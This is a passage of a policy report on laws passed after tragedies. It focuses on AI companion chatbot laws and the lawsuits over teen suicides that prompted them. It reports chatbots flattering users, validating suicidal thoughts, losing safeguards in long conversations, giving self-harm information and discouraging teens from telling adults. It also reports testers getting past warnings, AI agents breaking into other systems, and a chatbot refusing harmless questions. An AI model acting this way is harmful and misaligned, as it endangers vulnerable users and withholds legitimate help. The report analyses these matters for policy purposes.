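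Romano argues that leaving the details to regulators does not solve the problem. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the next crisis, called for 400 sets of rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Delegating that much mostly lets legislators blame an agency if the policy fails. She proposes that crisis laws contain a sunset clause, so that they lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Legislators would have to reconsider the law once they understood the crisis, and regulators could meanwhile grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale.

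The Columbia law professor John Coffee disagrees about what would happen at that second look. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but argues that investors can get reform only in a crisis. Investors are numerous and scattered, while financial firms are few, rich and organised, so the firms normally dominate. A crash makes it worthwhile for a politician to take up the investors' cause. When attention fades, regulators write weaker rules, enforcement slackens and the legislature starts to repeal parts of the law. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) found it under way again in the United States, with many of Dodd-Frank's reforms unimplemented or partly repealed, but not in Europe.

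If Coffee is right, an expiry clause would bring a law up for renewal when its opponents were strongest. Product safety has a similar imbalance, because bereaved parents are scattered and manufacturers have trade associations. If Congress's orders for crib and battery standards had carried expiry dates, the families might have had to win them again.

Coffee also says that legislators usually remove the flaws quickly, but the evidence for this is mixed. Congress fixed most of the problems with its 2008 lead limits within three years, without an expiry clause. But it has left public notification under Megan's Law in place for 30 years despite weak evidence that it works. This may be because the motorbike dealers, publishers and toy makers burdened by the lead limits could lobby, whereas few legislators want to be seen helping people on a sex offender register. Expiry clauses might be most useful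 for laws that burden people legislators are reluctant to help.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) challenges a premise that both professors share. It examines seven major American finance laws, from 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020, and finds that close elections and a bank merger, as well as crises, prompted legislation. Proposals also changed a great deal on their way through Congress, which counts against Romano's view that remedies are ready-made. But the study covers only landmark laws that passed, so it has the same selection problem as the table above.

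### What expiry clauses have done in Britain

In *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), the House of Lords Constitution Committee counted more than 30 bills that British governments had hurried through Parliament in about 20 years. The committee also asked witnesses whether haste produced bad law. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, said that rushed legislation "is invariably bad", but its witness could name only one fast-tracked law that had proved redundant or unworkable, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991.

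The House of Commons had taken that bill through all its stages in a single sitting after a series of attacks on adults and children. Critics blamed the speed for poor drafting and the many court cases that followed. Kenneth Baker, the minister responsible, blamed later amendments that had weakened the rule requiring courts to order banned dogs destroyed. He also asked what people would have said to him if he had waited and another child had died that July. Another witness, a law professor, conceded to the committee that it was hard to prove any link between scrutiny and quality.

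There was clearer evidence that proposals can pass with little scrutiny after a tragedy. Following the Omagh bombing in August 1998, Parliament passed a terrorism law in two days. The law made it easier to convict people of belonging to banned groups, but prosecutors told the committee they knew of no case in which they had used that power. The government had also added a long-planned offence of conspiring to commit crimes abroad, which was unrelated to the bombing.

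The best-known British expiry clause did little to make Parliament reconsider the law. The Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, passed after the Birmingham pub bombings, was due to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing it, and moved many of its provisions into a permanent law in 2000. Baker valued the regular debates, but the law professor Brice Dickson told the committee that they were short, that members had little evidence about how the Act was working, and that nobody asked whether ordinary law would be enough.

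An expiry date can also cause a second rush. In 2005 the government hurried a new terrorism law through in 17 days because powers from its 2001 law were about to run out. New Law Journal's *MPs give verdict on Covid laws* (2022) describes a different defect. Members voting every six months on the Coronavirus Act had to accept or reject the whole law.

These failures have more to do with how Parliament reviewed the laws than with the idea of reviewing them again. In 2010 the government agreed to explain and justify any request to fast-track a bill, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). The Lords committee wanted ministers to say whether the bill has an expiry clause and, if not, why, among other questions reproduced in Washminster's *fast track legislation* (2009). Ministers do not always comply. Laing, a Conservative peer on the committee,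 complained when a later bill was fast-tracked that they had left some of its questions unanswered.

None of the 15 laws in the table appears to have an expiry date on its main duty. Japan's law comes closest to a compromise, with an expert review after three years that could draw on sentencing figures and police records. A review of Kari's Law would have almost no data. A five-year expiry clause would have ended the rear visibility law in 2013, before the regulator had written the rule.

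### Do the faster laws do worse?

The table appears to support the critics of haste. Eight of the laws took 26 months or less from the death to enactment. Courts struck down all of Nova Scotia's law and part of Missouri's, and a Supreme Court justice has called Mississippi's probably unconstitutional. No court has struck down any of the seven slower laws, although some have limited how far back the Adam Walsh Act's rules can reach. But even if speed made no difference, the Nova Scotia, Missouri and Mississippi laws would all be among the eight fastest about one time in eight.

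All three are also laws about what people may say online or who may have an account, which courts examine much more strictly than rules about cribs. But the pattern remains among the six laws on online abuse and social media, where these three were the fastest. That would happen by chance one time in 20. The figure overstates the evidence that haste makes laws worse, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known and two of the three slower laws come from Britain and Japan, where courts are less ready to strike down such laws.

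Canada offers the fairest comparison because both its laws were subject to the same constitution and followed deaths six months apart. Nova Scotia took one month, and a judge struck down its law. The federal Parliament took 26 months, and its ban on sharing intimate images is still in force. But the federal offence covered a narrow kind of image, while Nova Scotia's definition covered almost any message that might upset someone. A rushed legislature may be more likely to write a definition that broad, though a slow one can too. Nova Scotia introduced and passed a better-drafted replacement within October 2017, after legislators had spent nearly two years with a judgment explaining what was wrong with the first version.

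The bills that failed also weaken the pattern. If Congress had passed the Meier bill in 2009, it would have been one of the slower laws, and a court would very possibly have struck it down.

Measured results show even less of a link between a law's speed and its quality. The two laws with the best evidence of fewer injuries, on pool drains and rear visibility, took more than five years to pass. But the Adam Walsh Act took 25 years and sorted offenders into tiers that predicted new offences badly, while Reese's Law took 20 months and deals with the source of most battery swallowings. The strongest evidence against a link is the 2008 consumer product law, whose crib rules and lead limits spent the same nine months in Congress. Congress had to rewrite the lead limits but has left the crib rules in place.

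The crib provisions gave the regulator nearly three years to turn existing voluntary standards into binding rules, while the lead limits were fixed numbers in the statute. The refrigerator law of 1956 passed before the tests behind it were finished, but it left officials to write the technical standard afterwards. Finding out what works appears to matter more than how long the legislature waits, and it can happen before or after a law is passed.

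Fifteen laws are enough to rule out the strong claims that fast laws always fail and slow ones always succeed, but too few to show whether haste makes a law somewhat more likely to fail. If 40 percent of fast laws failed and 20 percent of slow ones did, a study would need about 80 laws in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about 160 in total, and Kulig and Cullen found only 51 American laws named after crime victims in 26 years.

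## How are chatbots thought to have contributed to the deaths behind the new laws?

Legislatures wrote the AI companion laws while nearly all the lawsuits over the deaths were undecided, and no court appears to have found that a chatbot caused or contributed to anyone's death. Lawmakers have relied mostly on the families' court complaints and on what the companies have published about their own products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is one of the suspected faults. Researchers have also found that chatbots agree with people too readily. There is much less evidence that using a chatbot makes a teenager more likely to die by suicide.

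### The cases lawmakers cite

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleges that the conversations became sexual, that Sewell withdrew from other people, and that he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling did not determine why Sewell died.

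Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died three months before Sewell, but her family did not sue until September 2025. They allege that Character.AI chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and drew her into sexual conversations.

Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google told the courts that they had agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms. A settlement does not establish what caused a death, and because of these agreements a jury will probably not consider the question in these cases.

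Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian for whom Adam's Law is named, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from turning to his family.

OpenAI called Adam's death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company argued in its answer to the family's complaint that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It added that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. He had also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

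Adam's parents and OpenAI both cite message counts from the same chat log. His parents count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reports. Some of the 1,275 may be referrals to help, because a reply that gives someone a crisis line usually mentions suicide too. OpenAI's count of 100 referrals doesn't show what the other replies contained. A court would have to read the replies themselves, especially those from the days when Adam was in most danger.

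### The later suits

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

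Most of the people whose deaths led to the early suits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among the eight cases in the motion for coordination, for people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over about three months convinced him that life was suffering. If he had no such history, OpenAI cannot point to earlier illness as it did in Adam's case. But he could still have been ill without a diagnosis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in 2018 that more than half of people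 who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition.

Lawmakers have not always distinguished allegation from fact. The analysis of California's first companion chatbot bill, *SB 243* (2025), quotes the bill's author as writing that after Sewell's death it became "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". It also retells, based on a newspaper report, the case of a Belgian man who died after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026), is more careful and lists cases in which a chatbot "has been alleged to be a contributing factor".

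### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

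The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, as New Mexico did against Meta. Their main claim is that OpenAI told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. To win on that claim, they need to show that OpenAI misled people, which is easier than showing that a chatbot caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore provide little evidence about what happened to Adam Raine.

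Besides suicide, the suits cover medical and tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many rival products lack, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) points out that the states' allegations may all concern incidents from before then, though the states doubt that the new version is any safer. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

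### Seven alleged links

Taken together, the families and states describe seven ways in which a chatbot might contribute to a death.

1. Simulated attachment: the chatbot behaves like a friend or partner, and the user comes to prefer it to people.
2. Sycophancy: the chatbot agrees with the user, flatters them or validates what they feel, whether or not that is true or good for them.
3. Memory across sessions: the chatbot draws on earlier conversations, so the relationship seems continuous.
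4. Weakening safeguards: the chatbot responds well at first but less safely as a conversation grows.
5. Harmful information: the chatbot answers questions about methods of self-harm.
6. Discouragement from telling adults: the chatbot presents itself as the only one who understands.
7. Failure to alert anyone: the company's systems detect the danger, but no person acts.

The chat logs can show whether most of these things happened in a particular case. It is harder to establish whether they affected the outcome, which requires evidence from outside the lawsuits.

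### Attachment and loneliness

Roughly half of American teenagers have used companion chatbots, 24 percent use them at least weekly and 11 percent daily, according to figures the Assembly committee took from a Minnesota attorney general's report. Intense attachment seems much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

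Short experiments mostly suggest that companion chatbots help with loneliness. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos.

In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Conversations about personal matters slightly increased loneliness. The people who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to it more.

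Neither experiment closely matches the lawsuits, which involve teenagers over many months. A therapist diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder after he had begun using Character.AI, so in his case too, distress could have caused the heavy use, resulted from it, or both.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy comes largely from how companies train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. People tend to like being agreed with, so the model learns to agree.

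In the best-known study of chatbots' tendency to validate users, published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared answers from eleven AI models with answers from people. The models validated what users had done, including deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour, 49 percent more often than people did. This is a relative figure, so if people approved in 40 cases out of 100, the models would approve in about 60.

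Cheng's team also ran experiments with about 2,400 people. A single exchange with a sycophantic model left them more convinced that they had been right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

This is strong evidence that sycophancy exists and can change what people think. It is weaker evidence about suicide, because the participants asked about quarrels, and a model may be specifically trained to handle a crisis.

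Researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London have suggested how sycophancy could do more damage to someone who is ill. The user voices a distorted belief and the chatbot affirms it. The user then returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also affirms because it bases its reply on the conversation so far. Friends would normally break this cycle by disagreeing, but the user may have stopped talking to them. This is a theory about delusions, not a trial result. It is consistent with reports from psychiatrists, including one at the University of California, San Francisco, who has treated 15 patients with psychosis linked to chatbots. Doctors who see such patients have not concluded that chatbots cause the illness.

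### Long conversations and memory

On the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT in general and did not concede that this had happened to Adam.

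Long conversations can be more dangerous even if safeguards do not weaken. If each reply independently has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, a user who receives 100 replies has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply. Adam's parents describe thousands of exchanges with the chatbot.

In November 2025, independent testers at Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory reported a similar weakness. They found that leading chatbots handled a single explicit statement fairly well but missed warning signs scattered through a longer conversation.

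OpenAI has since published better results from its own tests. In October 2025 it ran more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the version released in August. OpenAI estimated that the updated model was more than 95 percent reliable in a separate set of long conversations. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, the older model at the centre of the coordinated lawsuits. The clinicians disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases, which shows that the right answer can be uncertain.

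OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further progress, with safe responses improving by 50 percent in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. That number is hard to interpret without the starting rate. It could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent, and a rate of 60 percent would still be alarming.

The same update shows that memory can also protect people. A question that looks innocent on its own may be dangerous when it comes from someone who discussed suicide the day before. ChatGPT now keeps short notes on earlier signs of serious danger for a limited time and uses them in later conversations. OpenAI reported 39 percent better performance on suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. Memory therefore doesn't seem to be a hazard in itself, since it can make a chatbot feel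 like a confidant but also let it recognise that someone is getting worse.

### Harmful information

In August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues published a test of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, which 13 clinicians sorted by how dangerous a direct answer would be, and asked ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions. In the next most dangerous group, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78 percent of the time, Claude 69 percent and Gemini 20 percent.

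Gemini was so cautious that it often declined to answer harmless factual questions that a worried parent might ask. The test used isolated questions, so it could not show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds in a more conversational test of ChatGPT. The chatbot usually gave warnings, but the researchers easily got past them and obtained detailed plans for self-injury and drug use, according to another Fortune report (2025). The study was not peer reviewed.

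These results come from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced several times. They are still relevant to the deaths in 2025, which involved models from the same period, but they are a poor guide to how chatbots would respond to a teenager today.

### Other people

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him and urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through. Arizona makes a similar allegation about teenagers in general. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly sent Adam to "trusted individuals". Both accounts could be true, because thousands of messages can contain both kinds of reply.

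OpenAI's tests suggest that earlier models often responded badly to users who seemed to rely on ChatGPT emotionally. The intended behaviour includes encouraging contact with real people. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations with such users, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in only half, and the October version did so in 97 percent. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to cause trouble, so ordinary users would have met such failures far less often.

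The facts about the failure to alert anyone are the least disputed. Tech Policy Press reports that, according to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers might refer threats against other people to the police, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. Parents had no way to receive a warning either. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced warnings for parents with linked accounts.

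OpenAI had a reasonable concern about privacy. A teenager who expects a call to the police may stop confiding in anyone, and some parents contribute to their child's distress. Detection is also inexact. OpenAI compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society put that at about 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The estimate shows how often a chatbot's reply might matter, but it does not show that ChatGPT made any of these people suicidal, since many people have such thoughts and some would naturally tell a chatbot.

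### How many deaths would happen anyway?

When a product is this popular, many people who die will have used it recently, even if the product is harmless. The CDC counted 1,952 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If 24 percent of teenagers use a companion chatbot every week, the number of suicides has not changed, and chatbots have no effect on suicide, about 470 weekly users in that age group would die by suicide each year, or nine a week. The number would be higher if unhappy teenagers are more likely to use chatbots.

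The number of lawsuits, a few dozen, is therefore not in itself evidence that chatbots cause suicide. But a real effect could easily go undetected. If weekly use raised a teenager's risk of suicide by 10 percent, about 47 more teenagers would die each year. The national total varies by roughly that much from year to year by chance, so the increase would probably not be noticeable in the statistics.

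A teenager who died may have been using a chatbot by coincidence, but any logged replies that validated a suicidal plan would be evidence about that death, as Molly Russell's Instagram history was at her inquest. Adam's history of suicidal thoughts would not rule out a finding that ChatGPT contributed, because a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

Lawsuits also cover only cases of alleged harm. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The students had chosen to use the app and were describing their own experience, so the study cannot show that Replika prevented any deaths. But if chatbots do sometimes prevent a death, no one will sue over it, and legislators who hear only from bereaved families will not learn of it.

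A better study would compare the chat histories of teenagers who died with those of similar, equally distressed teenagers who did not. Nobody seems to have published one, and the companies hold the logs it would require.

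## What do the new AI companion laws require, and will they stand in court?

California and New York regulate AI companions more strictly than any other American state. Both now restrict how a chatbot may behave towards a child, whereas earlier laws mostly required notices and crisis referrals. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and most of California's on 1 July, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. California's law looks more likely to survive a court challenge because it requires "reasonable measures" against listed behaviour and relies heavily on settings such as time limits, while New York's forbids broad kinds of output outright.

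### How California arrived at Adam's Law

California's first companion chatbot law was SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom's office (2025) announced that October with other child safety measures. It requires every operator to have a set procedure for responding when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and to refer such users to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users that it is not one. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

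SB 243 also defined "companion chatbot", and later California law uses the same definition. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Legislative staff read this as covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The definition excludes customer service bots, video game characters and standalone voice assistants.

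A stricter bill, AB 1064, reached the governor at the same time. It would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using the technology. His concern was reasonable because a chatbot's replies vary between conversations, so a company could hardly prove that its product was incapable of giving a harmful one. Excluding minors would have been the safest way to comply.

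Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Other child safety groups objected to the proposal's content and to a company helping to write its own regulations. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the bill that became Adam's Law, quotes one of these groups, Children Now, as finding "numerous loopholes" in the measure. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure on hold.

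Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026, and the committee's staff describe it and a parallel Assembly bill as building on the framework of the ballot measure. OpenAI therefore helped to draft the starting point for a law named after a boy whose parents are suing the company. Padilla's office reported in *A Victory for Children* that the Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September along with several other measures, including a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children, the local news site DanvilleSanRamon reported.

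### What Adam's Law requires

An operator must first find out which of its users are children. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age bracket, which the device passes to apps. The enacted text of SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to rely on that signal. An operator that doesn't want to sort its users can give everyone the children's protections instead. One that bars children is exempt from nearly all the other duties and only has to publish a description of how it checks ages.

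Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm. It must then take measures that reasonably reduce any risk it finds. While the chatbot is in use, the main duties are:

- Default settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next, sends no push notifications, and limits a child to one hour at a sitting and two hours a day. For users aged 16 and 17, the operator may leave memory on if it has controls to stop a long history from weakening its safeguards.
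- A crisis protocol. If the operator decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.
- Regular notices, in language a child can understand, that the child is talking to an AI.
- Reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing any of 14 listed things. These include encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

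If an operator knows from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. British families have campaigned for a similar duty on social media companies.

The first independent compliance audits are due by 1 January 2029 and then every two years, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The company sends the attorney general a summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause". The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, has also become law.

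### What bargaining changed

Seven provisions show how the bill changed between the 25 June 2026 draft, which the Assembly committee analysed, and the text that Newsom signed.

| Provision | June draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a parent | Within 12 hours, if a linked child's account shows a substantial risk of harm | One of two options when the danger is credible and imminent |
| Independent audits | Every year; full reports to the attorney general; anonymised data for researchers | Every two years from 2029; summaries to the attorney general; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
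| Incident reports | Anyone can report to the operator and read other reports | Anyone can report to the operator, and consumers to the attorney general by 2028; no right to read reports |
| Sycophancy | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Simulated romance and emotional reliance | Not listed | Operators must take reasonable measures against both |
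| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off at all times by default |
| Punitive damages | Available | Removed |

Lawmakers weakened the parental alert the most. The 12-hour rule was already in the March draft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), and it lasted until the final weeks. There was good reason to soften it, because a 12-hour alert for any "substantial risk" could have exposed a child to an abusive parent, and the enacted version makes an exception for that. But an operator can now comply by connecting the child to a crisis line without telling anyone else.

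The sponsors' press release makes the law sound stricter than it is. Senator Steve Padilla's office listed "provisions requiring notice to a parent" where there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, but the statute requires that notice only after a death or serious injury. The release also mentions mandatory audits without noting the revenue exemption, and an incident reporting system overseen by the attorney general, although the operator runs the main system itself.

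Sycophancy was the hardest thing to define. The June draft covered validation whose main purpose or effect was to keep the user engaged, to the point of impairing their autonomy or judgement. Business groups called this subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. The final wording is shorter, and a parent could understand it. It is also narrower, because it covers praise and flattery but not agreement, so it does not cover a chatbot that validates a false and dangerous belief without praising anyone.

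Another provision, added in a later draft and then removed, would have required operators to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, according to the bill's history on CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks California legislation. It was similar to the duty of care that the two houses of Congress disagree about in KOSA. The enacted law requires operators to reduce the risks they identify, which gives them less reason to look hard for risks.

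Some changes strengthened the bill. Several child safety groups wanted California to copy New York's ban on simulated friendship, and the Assembly committee suggested making the two bills more similar. The final text added romantic interest, claims of a special relationship and emotional reliance to the list.

Bargaining also appears to have created a six-month gap in protections for minors. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 would impose overlapping rules for minors. The legislature removed the overlap by deleting SB 243's rules for known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as California laws normally do, but the replacement rules do not start until 1 July. In between, California law will apparently not require break reminders for children or specific measures against sexually explicit images, though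 the crisis protocol will stay in force.

### New York's two laws

New York legislated first, in 2025. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) makes it illegal to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. The law protects adults and children equally. Assemblymember Alex Bores said that people can know they are talking to an AI and still come to treat it as human, and that the reminder is meant to interrupt this (BTPM, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors*, 2025). The law took effect in November 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to AI companies to remind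 them of it (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025).

The second law is very different. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, a week before she stood for re-election, and it gives companies about two months to comply. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that an operator may not provide to anyone unless it has determined that the user is not a minor. A user of unknown age therefore counts as a child. A chatbot has an unsafe feature if, at any point in an interaction, it does something on the list. The list includes:

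- suggesting that it is human, alive or experiences emotions;
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when asked;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- using personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
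- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help.

The rule on old information has no safety exception, but California's rule does, because its definition of memory leaves out information needed to keep the child safe.

New York's law also covers far more products. It applies to any generative AI system with a text or voice interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not people use it for company. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to similar wording in an earlier draft because it took in homework tutors, language apps and coding assistants. The final law exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so it still covers a general chatbot that a 17-year-old uses for homework.

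### Other states

By July 2026, twelve states, including California and New York, had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, a report for a privacy professionals' association. The laws fall into roughly four types.

The simplest laws require disclosure. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot if the customers might otherwise be misled. Other states regulate mental health uses. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, Nevada restricted it, and Utah limited how mental health chatbots use patients' data and advertise to them.

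Another group of laws follows SB 243 and New York's 2025 law, requiring notices, a crisis protocol and some extra protection for minors. Washington and Oregon passed such laws in spring 2026, and both allow individuals to sue. Only California and New York have adopted long lists of things a chatbot may not do with a child.

### Congress and other countries

Two of the three main proposals in Congress on companion chatbots are the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Newsom feared that AB 1064 would accidentally cause such a ban. The CHATBOT Act, from a bipartisan group of senators that includes Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would have parents manage a child's use through a family account.

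The chatbot part of the House's child safety package is the mildest of the three proposals. It began as the SAFE Bots Act, which as introduced would have required a chatbot to tell minors that it was an AI and not a licensed professional, give them crisis line details and suggest a break after three hours. These requirements are close to those already in California's SB 243. None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found members of both parties more willing to regulate AI than before but did not expect them to act quickly.

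Other countries have mostly extended broader laws. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and it bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since March 2026, Australia's online safety codes have required AI companion services to check users' ages before allowing sexual or self-harm content. The British government said in February 2026 that it would close a gap that left some chatbots outside the Online Safety Act.

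China has written rules specifically for human-like AI. A draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before a minor used an emotional companion, and a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. A final version followed in 2026.

### From death to law

| Law | Death counted from | Enacted | Main duty in force | Months from death to enactment | Months from enactment to duty |
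|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Sewell Setzer, Feb 2024 | May 2025 | Nov 2025 | 15 | 6 |
| California, SB 243 | Sewell Setzer, Feb 2024 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | 20 | 3 |
| California, Adam's Law | Adam Raine, Apr 2025 | Sep 2026 | Jul 2027 | 17 | 10 |
| New York, 2026 | Adam Raine, Apr 2025 | Oct 2026 | Jan 2027 | 18 | 3 |

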